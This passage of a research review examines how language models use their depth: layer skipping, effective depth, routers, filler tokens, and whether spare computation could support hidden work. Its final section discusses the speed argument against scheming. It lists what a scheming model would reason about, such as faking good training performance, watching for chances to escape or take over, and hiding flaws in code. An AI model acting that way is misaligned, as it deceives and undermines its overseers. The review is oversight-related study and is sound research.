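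More training might recover more of what was lost. Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether retraining on a very large scale would restore the gains from longer reasoning. But if that much training succeeded, the remaining layers would have learned to do what the deleted ones used to do. This would show that a shallower network can perform the task, but not that the deleted layers were unused in the original model.

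Deleting a layer removes it for every token, so the share of layers that a model can permanently lose is a lower limit on the share it could skip if the skipped layers varied by input.

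## Do harder tokens and harder problems use more of the network?

A model that could skip different layers for different inputs would presumably skip fewer on hard problems. Ordinary language models run every layer, but their later layers might still matter more when the problem is hard. Research on Llama and Qwen models found little or no sign of this. Some newer models learn to give certain tokens more computation than others, though not necessarily the tokens people would call hard.

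### What the two halves of a network do

To measure how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B contributes, Csordás and colleagues divided the length of the vector it adds by the length of the residual stream that enters it:

‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

This ratio stays fairly level through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. The drop is steepest for attention, so later layers bring in relatively little information from earlier tokens.

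The direction of each addition also changes near the middle. A cosine of zero with the stream means the layer is writing something new, a negative cosine means it is erasing something, and a positive cosine means it is strengthening what is already there. Apart from the earliest layers, the first half of the network mostly erases, and the second half mostly strengthens. This is only a hint about what the layers do, because if a layer erases one feature while writing another, the cosine shows only the erasure.

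Csordás and colleagues got firmer evidence from another version of their skipping test, in which they left out one layer for the whole text and measured how much what all later layers added changed. They recorded the largest change at any token in any prompt, so that even a rarely needed layer would show up. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the later additions a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Since these late layers barely affect later tokens but still matter for the current prediction, they seem to adjust it mostly without building on one another's results.

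The logit lens points to the same depth, where its top five tokens start to resemble the model's final top five. Researchers call this the effective depth, the layer after which a model mostly refines its current prediction and stops building new features.

The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and, less clearly, in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers hardly used one another's results from previous tokens, and the model combined information from earlier in the text only at around layer 40 of 64. So not every model builds in the first half of its layers and refines in the second.

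### Hard problems do not reach deeper

Csordás and colleagues then asked whether harder problems shift the work to later layers. They summarised each run in a depth score,

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. If all 80 layers mattered equally, the score would be about 40, and if only the first half mattered, about 20.

They compared problems across the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They also compared MQuAKE questions that require different known numbers of factual steps, or hops. For example, naming the capital of the country where an author was born takes two hops. With 20 random examples at each level, the score did not rise with difficulty or number of hops in either the Llama or the Qwen models.

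In a second intervention, the researchers tested individual steps by replacing one token's vector at one layer with an average vector that carried no information about the text, then checking whether the answer changed. If it did not, the network had already finished using that token by that layer. In Llama, all the numbers in a chain of sums stopped affecting the answer at about the same depth, near the middle, although the numbers for the last step should matter for longest because that step depends on the earlier results. Qwen 3 used more of its layers, but the depth was again the same for every step.

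Twenty examples per level are enough to reveal a large shift but not a small one. The depth score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it would miss extra computation that late layers do for a hard token's own prediction. A harder maths problem may just need more written steps, each no harder than those in an easy problem. The multi-hop questions are a better test in this respect because their short answers leave little room for intermediate steps.

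Tokens differ in how early their predictions become readable. Gupta and colleagues found that determiners reached the top rank about 15 layers before nouns. But a network could run the same sequence of operations for every token and still arrive at "the" in an earlier layer than a name.

### Three measures of effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated these tests on the Qwen 2.5 family, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also turned effective depth into a number, in three ways:

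- **Cosine:** the layer where the average cosine between the additions and the stream turns from negative to positive.
- **KL divergence:** the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final one falls below half its highest value.
- **Overlap:** the layer where the top five tokens of the logit lens first share more than 30% with the final top five.

The table gives the results on AIME24 as a fraction of the network's depth. In each pair, the first number is for the base model and the second is for a version that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering.

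| Parameters | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.92 |

The estimated share of layers that only refine the prediction depends heavily on the measure. For the 14-billion-parameter base model, 17 layers remain after the turning point by the cosine measure, but only 5 by KL divergence and 2 by overlap. Part of the gap probably comes from the logit lens, which often cannot decode a prediction that a trained readout would find. The thresholds of one half and 30% are also arbitrary. Hu and colleagues call their measures somewhat unstable, and in one case the KL measure put the effective depth of a 28-layer model at 0.07, or two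 layers.

Comparisons within one measure are safer. Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio is roughly stable across model sizes, though it rises a little in the table. Training for long reasoning raised it slightly in the smallest model and lowered it in the largest. Reasoning models apparently do better by running more forward passes rather than by using more of the network in each pass.

Task difficulty also made little difference, though the tasks ranged from everyday sentences to competition mathematics. If we average their results over all twelve models, the cosine measure rises from 0.62 on HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, to 0.66 on AIME24. The KL measure rises from 0.86 to 0.90, and overlap falls from 0.93 to 0.92. A rise of 0.04 is about two layers in a 48-layer network.

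### Why deeper models are still better

Deeper models perform better, even if many of their layers only refine the prediction. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open models and found that depth predicted test scores even after they controlled for width. They also trained linear maps to predict the layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Each layer of the larger model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one. The larger model appears to spread similar computation over more steps, although this evidence comes from a single pair of models.

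Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, put a number on the benefit. They split a model's loss, its average prediction error, into four parts:

L = A/m^a + B/ℓ^b + C/D^c + L₀

Here m is the width of the residual stream, ℓ the number of layers, D the amount of training data, and L₀ the loss that no model could avoid. Fitting this formula to about 200 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments gave b = 1.2 ± 0.3. If b = 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

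The first of the three explanations they considered is that each layer builds a higher level of abstraction on the one below. If so, the representations of simple inputs should stop changing early, while those of complex inputs should keep changing in later layers. In Pythia-410M, however, the representations of 99.6% of tokens turned by similar small angles in each of the middle layers. The remaining 0.4% mostly stopped changing early, and those that the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. This result covers far more varied text than the ten maths problems, and again depth barely varied with the input. However, a small turn can matter more than a large one, so similar angles don't prove that the turns were equally important.

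In the second explanation, layers take small steps along a smooth path, and more layers allow finer steps. In the third, many layers each compute a noisy estimate of the same overall change, and the residual stream averages the estimates. If the errors of ℓ layers are independent, the error of their average shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, loss grows with the square of the error, so loss falls as 1/ℓ, as in the Chinchilla data.

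To distinguish between these two explanations, Liu and colleagues trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate one with 128. After enough training, the exponent b approached 3 when all layers of the large network had the same weights, which makes its path smooth, but stayed near 1 when its layers had unrelated weights. In real language models, consecutive layers also change the stream in nearly unrelated directions, which favours the averaging explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because imitators of the smooth network also gave an exponent near 1 early in training, and Liu and colleagues cannot exclude other mechanisms. They also allow that layers may form groups with different functions and average only within each group.

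If averaging is the right explanation, a model would still work after losing any one of its middle layers, even though each layer makes the estimate a little less noisy. The extra noise from losing one might never change an easy token, but it could change which token the model picks when two candidates are close.

### A separate path for each problem

In all these tests, the networks ran their layers in the usual order. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) instead searched for a separate path through the layers for each question. It left the weights of small Llama 3 and OLMoE models unchanged and allowed the path to skip or repeat blocks of up to four layers. For each question, the search tried 200 variations, concentrating on those that had done well so far. It rewarded paths that led to the right answer and penalized longer paths.

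The search found a shorter path that also gave the right answer for more than 75% of the questions a model answered correctly, and a path that corrected the error for more than 60% of those the model got wrong. Even the shortest fifth of the successful paths used only 12 to 23% fewer layers than the full model.

The search used the right answer to decide which paths to reward, so it shows that a path exists but not that a model could find it when the answer is unknown. On multiple-choice questions, even the evidence that a path exists is weaker than it seems, because the search can reach the right option by chance. One 3-billion-parameter base model scored 27.8% on a set of easy science questions, barely better than guessing among four options, and the search raised this to 95.8%. But ten independent guesses would include the right option 94% of the time, and the search had 200 attempts.

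A follow-up by Li, Li and Zhou (2026), also called *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, used only mathematics problems, where the model has to produce a number and a correct answer is less likely to be luck. It still found shorter paths for 71.9% of the problems that the models already solved. Repeating layers helped more than skipping them at every difficulty level, and combining the two helped most. For Qwen3-8B, the share of the hardest problems with some successful path rose from 8.6% with the normal path to 18.7% with skipping, 22.5% with repeating and 44.2% with both. Paths that ran more layers were also right more often on average. Hard problems can evidently benefit from extra computation in the right place, which the standard network doesn't supply.

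Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs*, checked how many of these paths were flukes. They ran a similar search on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that they presented as text with four possible answers. Two thirds of the paths the search accepted failed when the researchers reordered the answers.

A separate test on general knowledge questions, run on two small models at many stages of training, counted a path only if it gave the right answer in two independent attempts. At every stage, choosing the best path for each question would have raised accuracy by 6 to 24 percentage points. So better paths exist for many questions, but choosing them still requires knowing which answers are right.

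### Finding the path without the answer

A router would have to select the path based on the question or the model's internal states. In their follow-up, Li and colleagues trained PoLar, a router with about 2.1 million parameters, on the paths their search had found. PoLar takes the question as input and selects the whole path before the language model starts running.

The table compares PoLar with two earlier routers. MindSkip can skip attention sublayers, and Dr.LLM can skip or repeat single layers. The first two columns give Li and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 3B on the easiest and hardest mathematics problems. The last column gives the average that Štefánik and colleagues measured for seven other models on MMLU. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

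| Router | Easiest mathematics | Hardest mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full network) | 51.1 | 26.1 | 66.0 |
| MindSkip | 14.2 | 4.8 | 44.5 |
| Dr.LLM | 51.1 | 18.0 | 62.3 |
| PoLar | 54.6 | 26.9 | 66.0 |

MindSkip had done well in its developers' tests, which ranked the given answer options by likelihood. When the models had to write their answers here, the damage became visible, as it did with permanent layer removal. PoLar avoided such losses, but when Štefánik and colleagues trained it on 490 MMLU questions, it learned to run the network almost unchanged. They trained some of the routers with a reduced budget, so better versions may be possible.

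PoLar also saves very few layers. On a 24-layer mixture-of-experts model, it ran an average of 23.30 layers for the easiest problems and 23.76 for the hardest. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points on the easiest problems and 9.4 on the hardest. Li and colleagues report that the time per run fell by 17% on the easy problems, but skipping 0.7 of a layer accounts for only about 9 of the 62 milliseconds saved. Although the search had found shorter paths for most solved problems, the router cut the average path by at most 3%.

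Štefánik and colleagues had more success choosing one path for a whole task, using a few solved examples, and switching to it only when the model was more confident in the resulting answer. On MMLU, this raised average accuracy by 1.4 points over the normal path, with most of the gain coming from the weakest model. On ARC-AGI, choosing a path for each puzzle from its own two or three examples raised the weakest model's accuracy from 27.1% to 42.9%, but the stronger Qwen3-8B fell from 73.3% to 69.9% on the same puzzles.

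The paths that helped nearly always ran a short block of early or middle layers a second time. This added computation, so the gains provide little evidence about how many layers a model could do without.

### Models that learn to vary their computation

Ordinary models may use a fixed depth because of how developers train them. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on arithmetic alone, and later steps of a calculation did use later layers. The effect was stronger when the networks were trained to predict only the answers and not the questions, perhaps because the wording of a question is unpredictable and takes up capacity. It was also stronger in a design that reuses the same layers several times. On calculations longer than those in training, that design got 63% right when it was trained to predict only answers, compared with 36% when it was trained to predict the questions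 too. The researchers judged the use of depth from just four examples. Further training of an existing Llama model on the same arithmetic changed little, so the pattern may be hard to change once it has formed.

Other developers build the variation into the network. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) limits each layer to a fixed number of the tokens in a sequence. A router scores the tokens, the highest-scoring ones go through attention and the feed-forward sublayer, and the others bypass the layer. The total computation is therefore known in advance, but its distribution over tokens depends on the text. These models matched ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computation, and they could generate text more than 50% faster. Because each pass takes less computation, the same training budget allows more passes or a larger network, so the result doesn't show that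 an ordinary model could start skipping the same share of its work without performing worse.

Like the model of Moosa and colleagues, Mixture-of-Recursions varies depth by applying a shared block of layers a different number of times to different tokens, and it learns when to stop. Štefánik and colleagues note that such models need training from the start, and that the stopping rule they learn depends on their training data.

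LongCat-Flash applies the idea at a much larger scale, with 560 billion parameters and a router that can vary the number of working experts per token. Each of its 28 layers has 512 working experts and 256 zero-computation experts, which return their input unchanged. The router always picks 12 experts per token in each layer, so if 5 of them are zero-computation experts, the token gets 7 working experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Jiguo Li, 2026) lists fixed numbers for other mixture-of-experts models: 8 of 128 for Qwen3-235B, 8 of 384 for Kimi K2 and 4 of 128 for GPT-OSS-120B.

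Left to itself, the model made too little use of the zero-computation experts. This is unsurprising, since ordinary training rewards better predictions and gives no credit for saving computation. The developers at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, therefore control the average from outside. The router adds a bias b(i) to the score of each working expert i when it selects experts, but not when it weights their outputs. After each training step, the bias changes by

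Δb(i) = μ · [8/(12 · 512) − T(i)/(12 · T)]

where T is the number of tokens in the batch, T(i) is the number that went to expert i, and μ sets the speed of adjustment. The first term is the target share for each expert, about 0.13% of all selections. An expert that gets less than this becomes easier to select, and one that gets more becomes harder. When all 512 are on target, they fill an average of 8 of the 12 places, and the zero-computation experts fill the other 4. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, the average settled after about 20 billion tokens of training and then stayed within 1% of the target.

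The number of active parameters per token ranges from 18.6 to 31.3 billion and averages about 27 billion. This range matches the limits of the design. The difference of 12.7 billion is almost exactly the size of 12 experts in each of 28 layers, so the lower figure is for a token that gets no working experts in any layer, and the upper figure is for one that gets 12 in every layer. Even a token at the lower limit uses 69% of the average, because attention and the other feed-forward sublayers always run.

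Typical differences are probably much smaller. If the standard deviation of 3 working experts describes a single layer, a token's total would vary by about 2% around the average if its allocations in different layers are unrelated, and by about 12% if a token that gets more in one layer gets more in all of them.

To test whether this flexibility helps, the Meituan team trained two smaller models with the same average computation. One gave every token 8 working experts and used 6 billion parameters. The other picked 12 experts per token from the mixed pool, of which an average of 8 were working experts, and could use between 4.2 and 7.0 billion parameters. The flexible model had a consistently lower loss on new text, although the report shows the gap only as a curve. Moving computation from some tokens to others therefore improved prediction, so the extra experts must have helped some tokens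 more than others. The tokens that got fewer working experts might still have benefited from more.

The router gave English text more working experts than Chinese or mathematical text. In the first layer, it gave fewer to function words, numbers and punctuation marks than to other tokens. The pattern was less clear in the last layer, but in a Chinese example, the tokens just before punctuation marks tended to get fewer. The developers suggest that early layers allocate computation by the token itself and later layers by how hard the next token is to predict. This would fit the evidence from draft models, which predict worked solutions more easily than chat. A difficult proof can consist largely of predictable tokens, and a router that allocates computation by predictability will give most of them less than it gives the tokens of a casual conversation.

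## Can a model use the spare computation for something else?

Few models have a router that can give predictable tokens less computation. The others run a full forward pass for every token, and they might use any computation that a predictable token does not need for other work, such as preparing a later sentence or solving an unrelated problem. How far that work could get depends on how the model passes results from one token to the next.

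### Results move up through the layers but not down

Attention in each layer reads the keys and values that the same layer computed for earlier tokens, using only the output of lower layers. If layer 60 computes a result at one token, later tokens can read it only in layer 61 and above.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, picture the tokens running from left to right and the layers from bottom to top. Hidden results can travel right or up, but not down. A model can get around this by writing the result as text, because a written token enters the next pass at the bottom, where every layer can use it. But text is a narrow channel, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 numbers.

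Suppose each step of a silent calculation takes 8 layers. A network with 80 layers can then do at most ten steps in a row, whether it does them all at one token or spreads them over a thousand. If every token needs the first 40 layers for its own prediction, the remaining 40 have room for only five steps. A thousand tokens could then fit a thousand separate five-step calculations, but not one calculation of 5,000 steps. This limit may partly explain why skipping late layers in Llama 3.1 70B hardly affected later tokens.

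Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate how many operations a model can do one after another without writing anything down. For a standard network with L layers, a residual stream of width d and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. The logarithms come from sums, because adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds. For Llama 3.1 70B, the formula gives 6,320 operations at 1,024 tokens and 6,880 at 131,072 tokens. A text 128 times as long therefore adds only 9% to the depth, although it multiplies the number of positions that can work in parallel by 128.

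Other designs can avoid the limit. Some experimental models feed a vector back into the network instead of a written token, and each such step adds to their depth. Looped models, which run the same layers several times, multiply their depth by the number of loops. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes a whole block of text and then revises it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its depth at 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret the states between revisions, and 1.1 times if they can.

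The leading companies do not publish their designs, so outsiders can't calculate the depth of their models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those earlier models.

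### Computation on filler tokens

Researchers can measure how much extra positions help a model by putting filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. The model must answer without writing any reasoning. The dots add no information, so if accuracy rises, the model has probably done useful computation at their positions.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites tests in which two early models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens than without them. The paper then shows that a network can learn to use filler, using a Llama model with 4 layers and 34 million parameters. The model had to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short row of digits, and the rows are added position by position, keeping only the last digit of each sum.

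A list of 12 items has 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. One layer can add a different pair at each dot, the next can check whether a third item cancels that sum, and the model can then check at the answer position whether any dot had a match. The model learned to solve the task perfectly with dots, but its accuracy was much lower without them, even after five times as many training steps.

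The network learned to use the dots only when the training data also contained written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Training on solutions in which each step depended on the one before did not work, and most reasoning that people write down has this form.

Pfau and colleagues also explain why filler cannot help a transformer solve problems outside a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its width can grow with the input. Without written reasoning, a transformer can solve only problems in this class. Filler makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so it may let the model solve more problems within TC⁰ but none outside it.

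Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler tokens without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and had them answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right with no filler and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer.

The content of the filler made little difference. Opus 4.5 scored 50% with dots, 51% with meaningless Latin and 51% with the problem repeated five times. One reader suggested that the longer prompt might signal that a correct answer was expected. To test this, Greenblatt told the model that it would get filler to give it "extra space to process the problem", then left the filler out. The model scored 45.8%, about the same as with neither the filler nor the message about it, so the gain came from the extra positions.

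The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the models, without and with filler. The arithmetic problems each have five to seven operations.

| Model | Arithmetic | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 → 58.7 | 45.2 → 51.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3 → 35.0 | 30.2 → 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 → 56.8 | 39.4 → 46.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 → 31.8 | 46.1 → 53.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 → 26.2 | 27.0 → 29.1 |
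| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 → 14.2 | 20.9 → 20.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 28.2 → 30.4 |

The models that were already good at answering without reasoning gained the most from filler. Filler can also lower scores. Gemini 3 Pro lost 21 points on arithmetic, though it gained 7 on the competition problems. In other models, very long filler often reduced the gain. All these models are at least about a year old, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

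### What happens at the filler positions

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines the internal computation of two large open models as the models use filler. The problems have known intermediate results, as in "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The table gives accuracy in percent without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
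|---|---|---|
| Sum of two recalled numbers | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter in a name the model must recall | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

DeepSeek V3's accuracy nearly doubled on systems of equations, though it had gained only 1 or 2 points in Greenblatt's tests. The value of extra positions evidently depends a lot on the problem, and it also depends on the model. A Qwen3 model of comparable size gained 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

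Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to read the intermediate values at the filler positions. When the model added two atomic numbers correctly, the first number appeared early in the row of dots, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

To test whether the model used these values, researchers replaced the keys and values stored at the filler positions with those from another problem, the donor. In 409 pairs of equation problems, the donor's answer typically moved from 236th place among the model's candidate tokens to 15th. The replacement changed the model's answer 35% of the time but produced the donor's answer in only 6% of cases. The filler positions therefore contribute to the answer but do not fully determine it.

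The equation problems also showed where the computation happens. In each problem, the model had to find one variable, multiply it, use the product to find a second variable, and so on. Without filler, all these values appeared at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer near the top. With 25 dots, they followed the same layer order but appeared at different dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the token that stated it. Filler thus spreads the work of a single pass over several positions, as we would expect from the limit on depth.

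One plausible reason that extra positions help with a chain of dependent steps is that a single position has to keep the operands, the partial results and the answer in one vector, where they can interfere with each other. With more positions, the network can store these values separately or calculate the same step more than once, but the chain still has to fit into the available layers.

### From dots to written lines

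A dot in a row of dots is about as easy to predict as a token can be, and in most of these tests the researcher supplied the filler, so the model did not have to write it. Filler experiments therefore measure how much the computation at a position can contribute when almost none of it is needed to predict the next token. They don't show how much computation is spare at each token of a report or a program.

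Kimi K2.5 also benefited from filler that it wrote itself. Brauer and colleagues asked it to write filler before answering, and it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, counting to 25 first raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

*Preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift* tests a task slightly closer to ordinary writing. Each model saw an arithmetic problem, wrote "the quick brown fox" up to 240 times on numbered lines, and then answered. The length of problem that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half the time rose from about five operations after one line to about six after 240 lines. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved slightly, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 showed no clear gain.

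Those 240 lines contain roughly 1,900 tokens. The gain for Opus 4.5 soon levelled off at about 0.8 of an operation, even with more than 10,000 lines. When it could reason in writing, it solved more than 99% of the problems at every level, up to ten operations. For this kind of calculation, a very large number of extra positions helps less than a few written steps.

The same experiments tested whether a model could carry results forward through its choice of words, which would get around the limit on depth. Opus 4.5 did no better after writing its own prose than after prose the researcher supplied, which gave it no choice of words. It did worst when it had to write vague remarks about solving the problem. So there was no sign that it stored intermediate results in its wording.

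None of these tests measured how the arithmetic affected the quality of the accompanying text. Repeating a phrase is too simple to show much loss of quality, and the researcher discarded responses that broke the required format. An experiment on usable capacity has to score both the arithmetic and the text.

### Two tasks at once

In an early experiment of this kind, *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs*, meemi and Järviniemi tested whether GPT-3.5 could compute two results at a single position. They trained it to apply a function repeatedly and give only the final number. It managed about six applications of one function. When it had to apply two functions and add the results, it could apply each function once but not twice. In a test with alternating additions and multiplications, it learned five operations on one starting number. With two starting numbers, it managed about three operations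 on one and one on the other.

If the model could have run both calculations side by side, the total number of steps should have risen, but it stayed the same or fell. This is weak evidence about current models because GPT-3.5 is old and OpenAI's training service may have adjusted only a small part of it.

The closest direct test on recent models is a counting task. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) asks models how many letters are in a long row of identical letters. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity among 205 models was 50 letters. In 77 models that can work with or without written reasoning, turning reasoning on did not change the median, perhaps because a note such as "20 so far" does not help a model find its place again among identical letters. The limit therefore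 seems to depend mainly on what the network can track internally.

Dai and Fan then gave Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash another task along with the counting. The prompt presented that task first and the row of letters afterwards, and the model had to reply with two numbers, one for each task. There were three kinds of additional task:

- **Pointer chain:** follow links from word to word and report the number at the end.
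- **Row rule:** apply a stated change to a row of digits and count one digit in the result.
- **Grid rule:** do the same with a two-dimensional grid.

For the two rule tasks, the researchers chose a size equal to 60% of what the model could handle on its own.

A longer prompt could make counting harder, so the experiment had two controls of similar length. One was a grid with the answer printed in the prompt, and the other was a passage followed by a question about a fact in it. The researchers measured counting capacity five times in each condition. The table gives the average as a fraction of the model's capacity when it only counted. That capacity was 95 letters for Claude Sonnet 5 and 357 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

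| Additional task | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Control: grid with printed answer | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Control: reading question | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Pointer chain | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Row rule | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Grid rule | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The pointer chain clearly reduced Claude's counting. All five measurements fell between 62 and 64 letters, compared with 91 to 100 for counting alone, although Claude followed the chain correctly every time. Claude can follow a chain of about 300 links when that is its only task, so a task that looks easy by itself can still reduce performance on another task done at the same time.

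The grid rule may have reduced Gemini's counting, but this is much less certain. The difference from counting alone had a p-value of 0.03, and across six comparisons, chance would produce at least one value that low about 17% of the time. The result also did not clearly differ from the control with the printed answer.

Neither model counted worse with the row rule than with the controls, and both still got about 90% of the rule answers right. This is the best evidence that the spare capacity is usable, because the models seem to have done two demanding tasks at once with little loss. But the measurements are too noisy to rule out a modest loss. Gemini's capacity ranged from 290 to 394 in five measurements of counting alone. In an earlier round with only one measurement per condition, the row rule appeared to cut capacity by 36% in Gemini and 28% in Claude, but both effects disappeared on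 repetition.

With the grid rule, Claude counted as well as it did in the controls but answered only 65% of the grid questions correctly. Scoring only the counting would not have revealed this loss of accuracy.

Dai and Fan caution that their results are consistent with the tasks sharing a capacity but don't rule out other kinds of interference. Some details support this caution. Claude's count occasionally broke down at 63 or 64 letters even without the pointer chain, so the chain may trigger a particular failure instead of using up a shared resource. In an open Qwen model, the controls alone cut counting capacity roughly in half, so preceding text can interfere as much as a task. The models could also reason in writing, and Claude used about 800 reasoning tokens for a typical grid problem, so it may have worked on the tasks one after the other instead of within the same forward passes.

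Interference also appears in language tasks. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura, 2026) found that mixing arithmetic into a sentence changed how GPT-4o and two OpenAI reasoning models interpreted it. Like the counting experiment, this result shows that tasks can disturb one another, but it doesn't show which part of the network they compete for.

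### Planning for later words

In ordinary text, the most natural use for spare computation is to help predict later tokens. As we saw earlier, drafters can predict future tokens from a target model's states. Pfau and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wu and others, which found that, on average, the computation at one token also improves predictions several tokens later.

The same work can help a model predict both the current token and later ones, so a benefit to later tokens doesn't have to come from spare computation. For example, after "The capital of France", a network may represent Paris in order to predict the next few words. That representation also helps with the rest of the paragraph. Only work that helps a later token without helping the current one would count as a separate use of the forward pass.

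Rhyme is a clearer case. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it has already selected the rhyme word by the time it starts the line. The rhyme word helps little in predicting the first word of the line, but it affects the words that lead up to the rhyme. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the planned word inside the network with another, Claude wrote a different line. Hugging Face's *J-Space* notes that Anthropic had previously traced this kind of planning in the older Claude 3.5 Haiku.

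They found the planned word with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, it identifies the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. Anthropic calls the set of these patterns the J-space. The logit lens, by contrast, reads only what the model would write next.

Planning a rhyme shows that a network can use computation at one token to prepare for another several words later. Training rewards this directly because the plan improves later predictions, so rhyme planning is weaker evidence that a network would have room for work that doesn't help produce the text.

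### Keeping an unrelated idea active

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic asked Claude models to copy out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated subject, such as aquariums. In another condition, it told them not to think about that subject. The models wrote the same sentence in both conditions, according to Transformer's news report *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed* reports that when the models were told to think about a particular word, activity related to that word rose in the middle layers.

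The 2026 study repeated this with the Jacobian lens. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, its J-space contained "orange" and "fruits". Mentioning the topic causes part of this effect. A concept was less active when Claude was told not to think of it than when Claude was told to think of it, but much more active than when the prompt never mentioned it.

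Anthropic also asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. "Nine" appeared in the J-space, followed by "seven" in later layers, and the text Claude wrote contained nothing about arithmetic. The model can therefore use at least some spare computation for an unrelated calculation, though this one was very small, and its two steps fit easily into the layers of a single pass.

Copying is the easiest kind of writing because the next word is already in the prompt. The results don't show whether Claude could do the same sum while writing a proof, or whether doing so would make the proof worse.

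The J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up less than a tenth of the network's activity. In another experiment in the 2026 study, Anthropic's researchers removed the J-space's most active contents at every token. Claude still wrote fluently, and it answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its performance on problems that need several steps of reasoning fell almost to zero, and it wrote worse summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller model.

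Writing fluent text seems to require little of the J-space, so much of it could be free for other work while a model writes routine sentences. When the text is difficult, the model needs the same few dozen places to hold intermediate results for the text itself. An unrelated calculation would probably interfere least with easy text and most with text that requires reasoning.

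## What does spare computation imply for the cost of scheming in frontier models?

The speed argument against scheming is that a schemer's extra reasoning would take computation away from its task and lower its reward. The strength of this argument depends on how much computation the task leaves unused.

### The speed argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes three kinds of reasoning that a schemer needs and other models don't:

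- It has to decide to do well in training. A schemer doesn't value good performance for its own sake, so it must work out that performing well now will bring power later.
- It has to check whether the time has come to escape or take over, often enough to catch a real opportunity and carefully enough to avoid a trap.
- It may try to undermine its developers while they are still in control, for example by hiding weaknesses in code. This takes planning, and more planning to avoid getting caught. A schemer could also simply wait, so Carlsmith treats this kind as optional.

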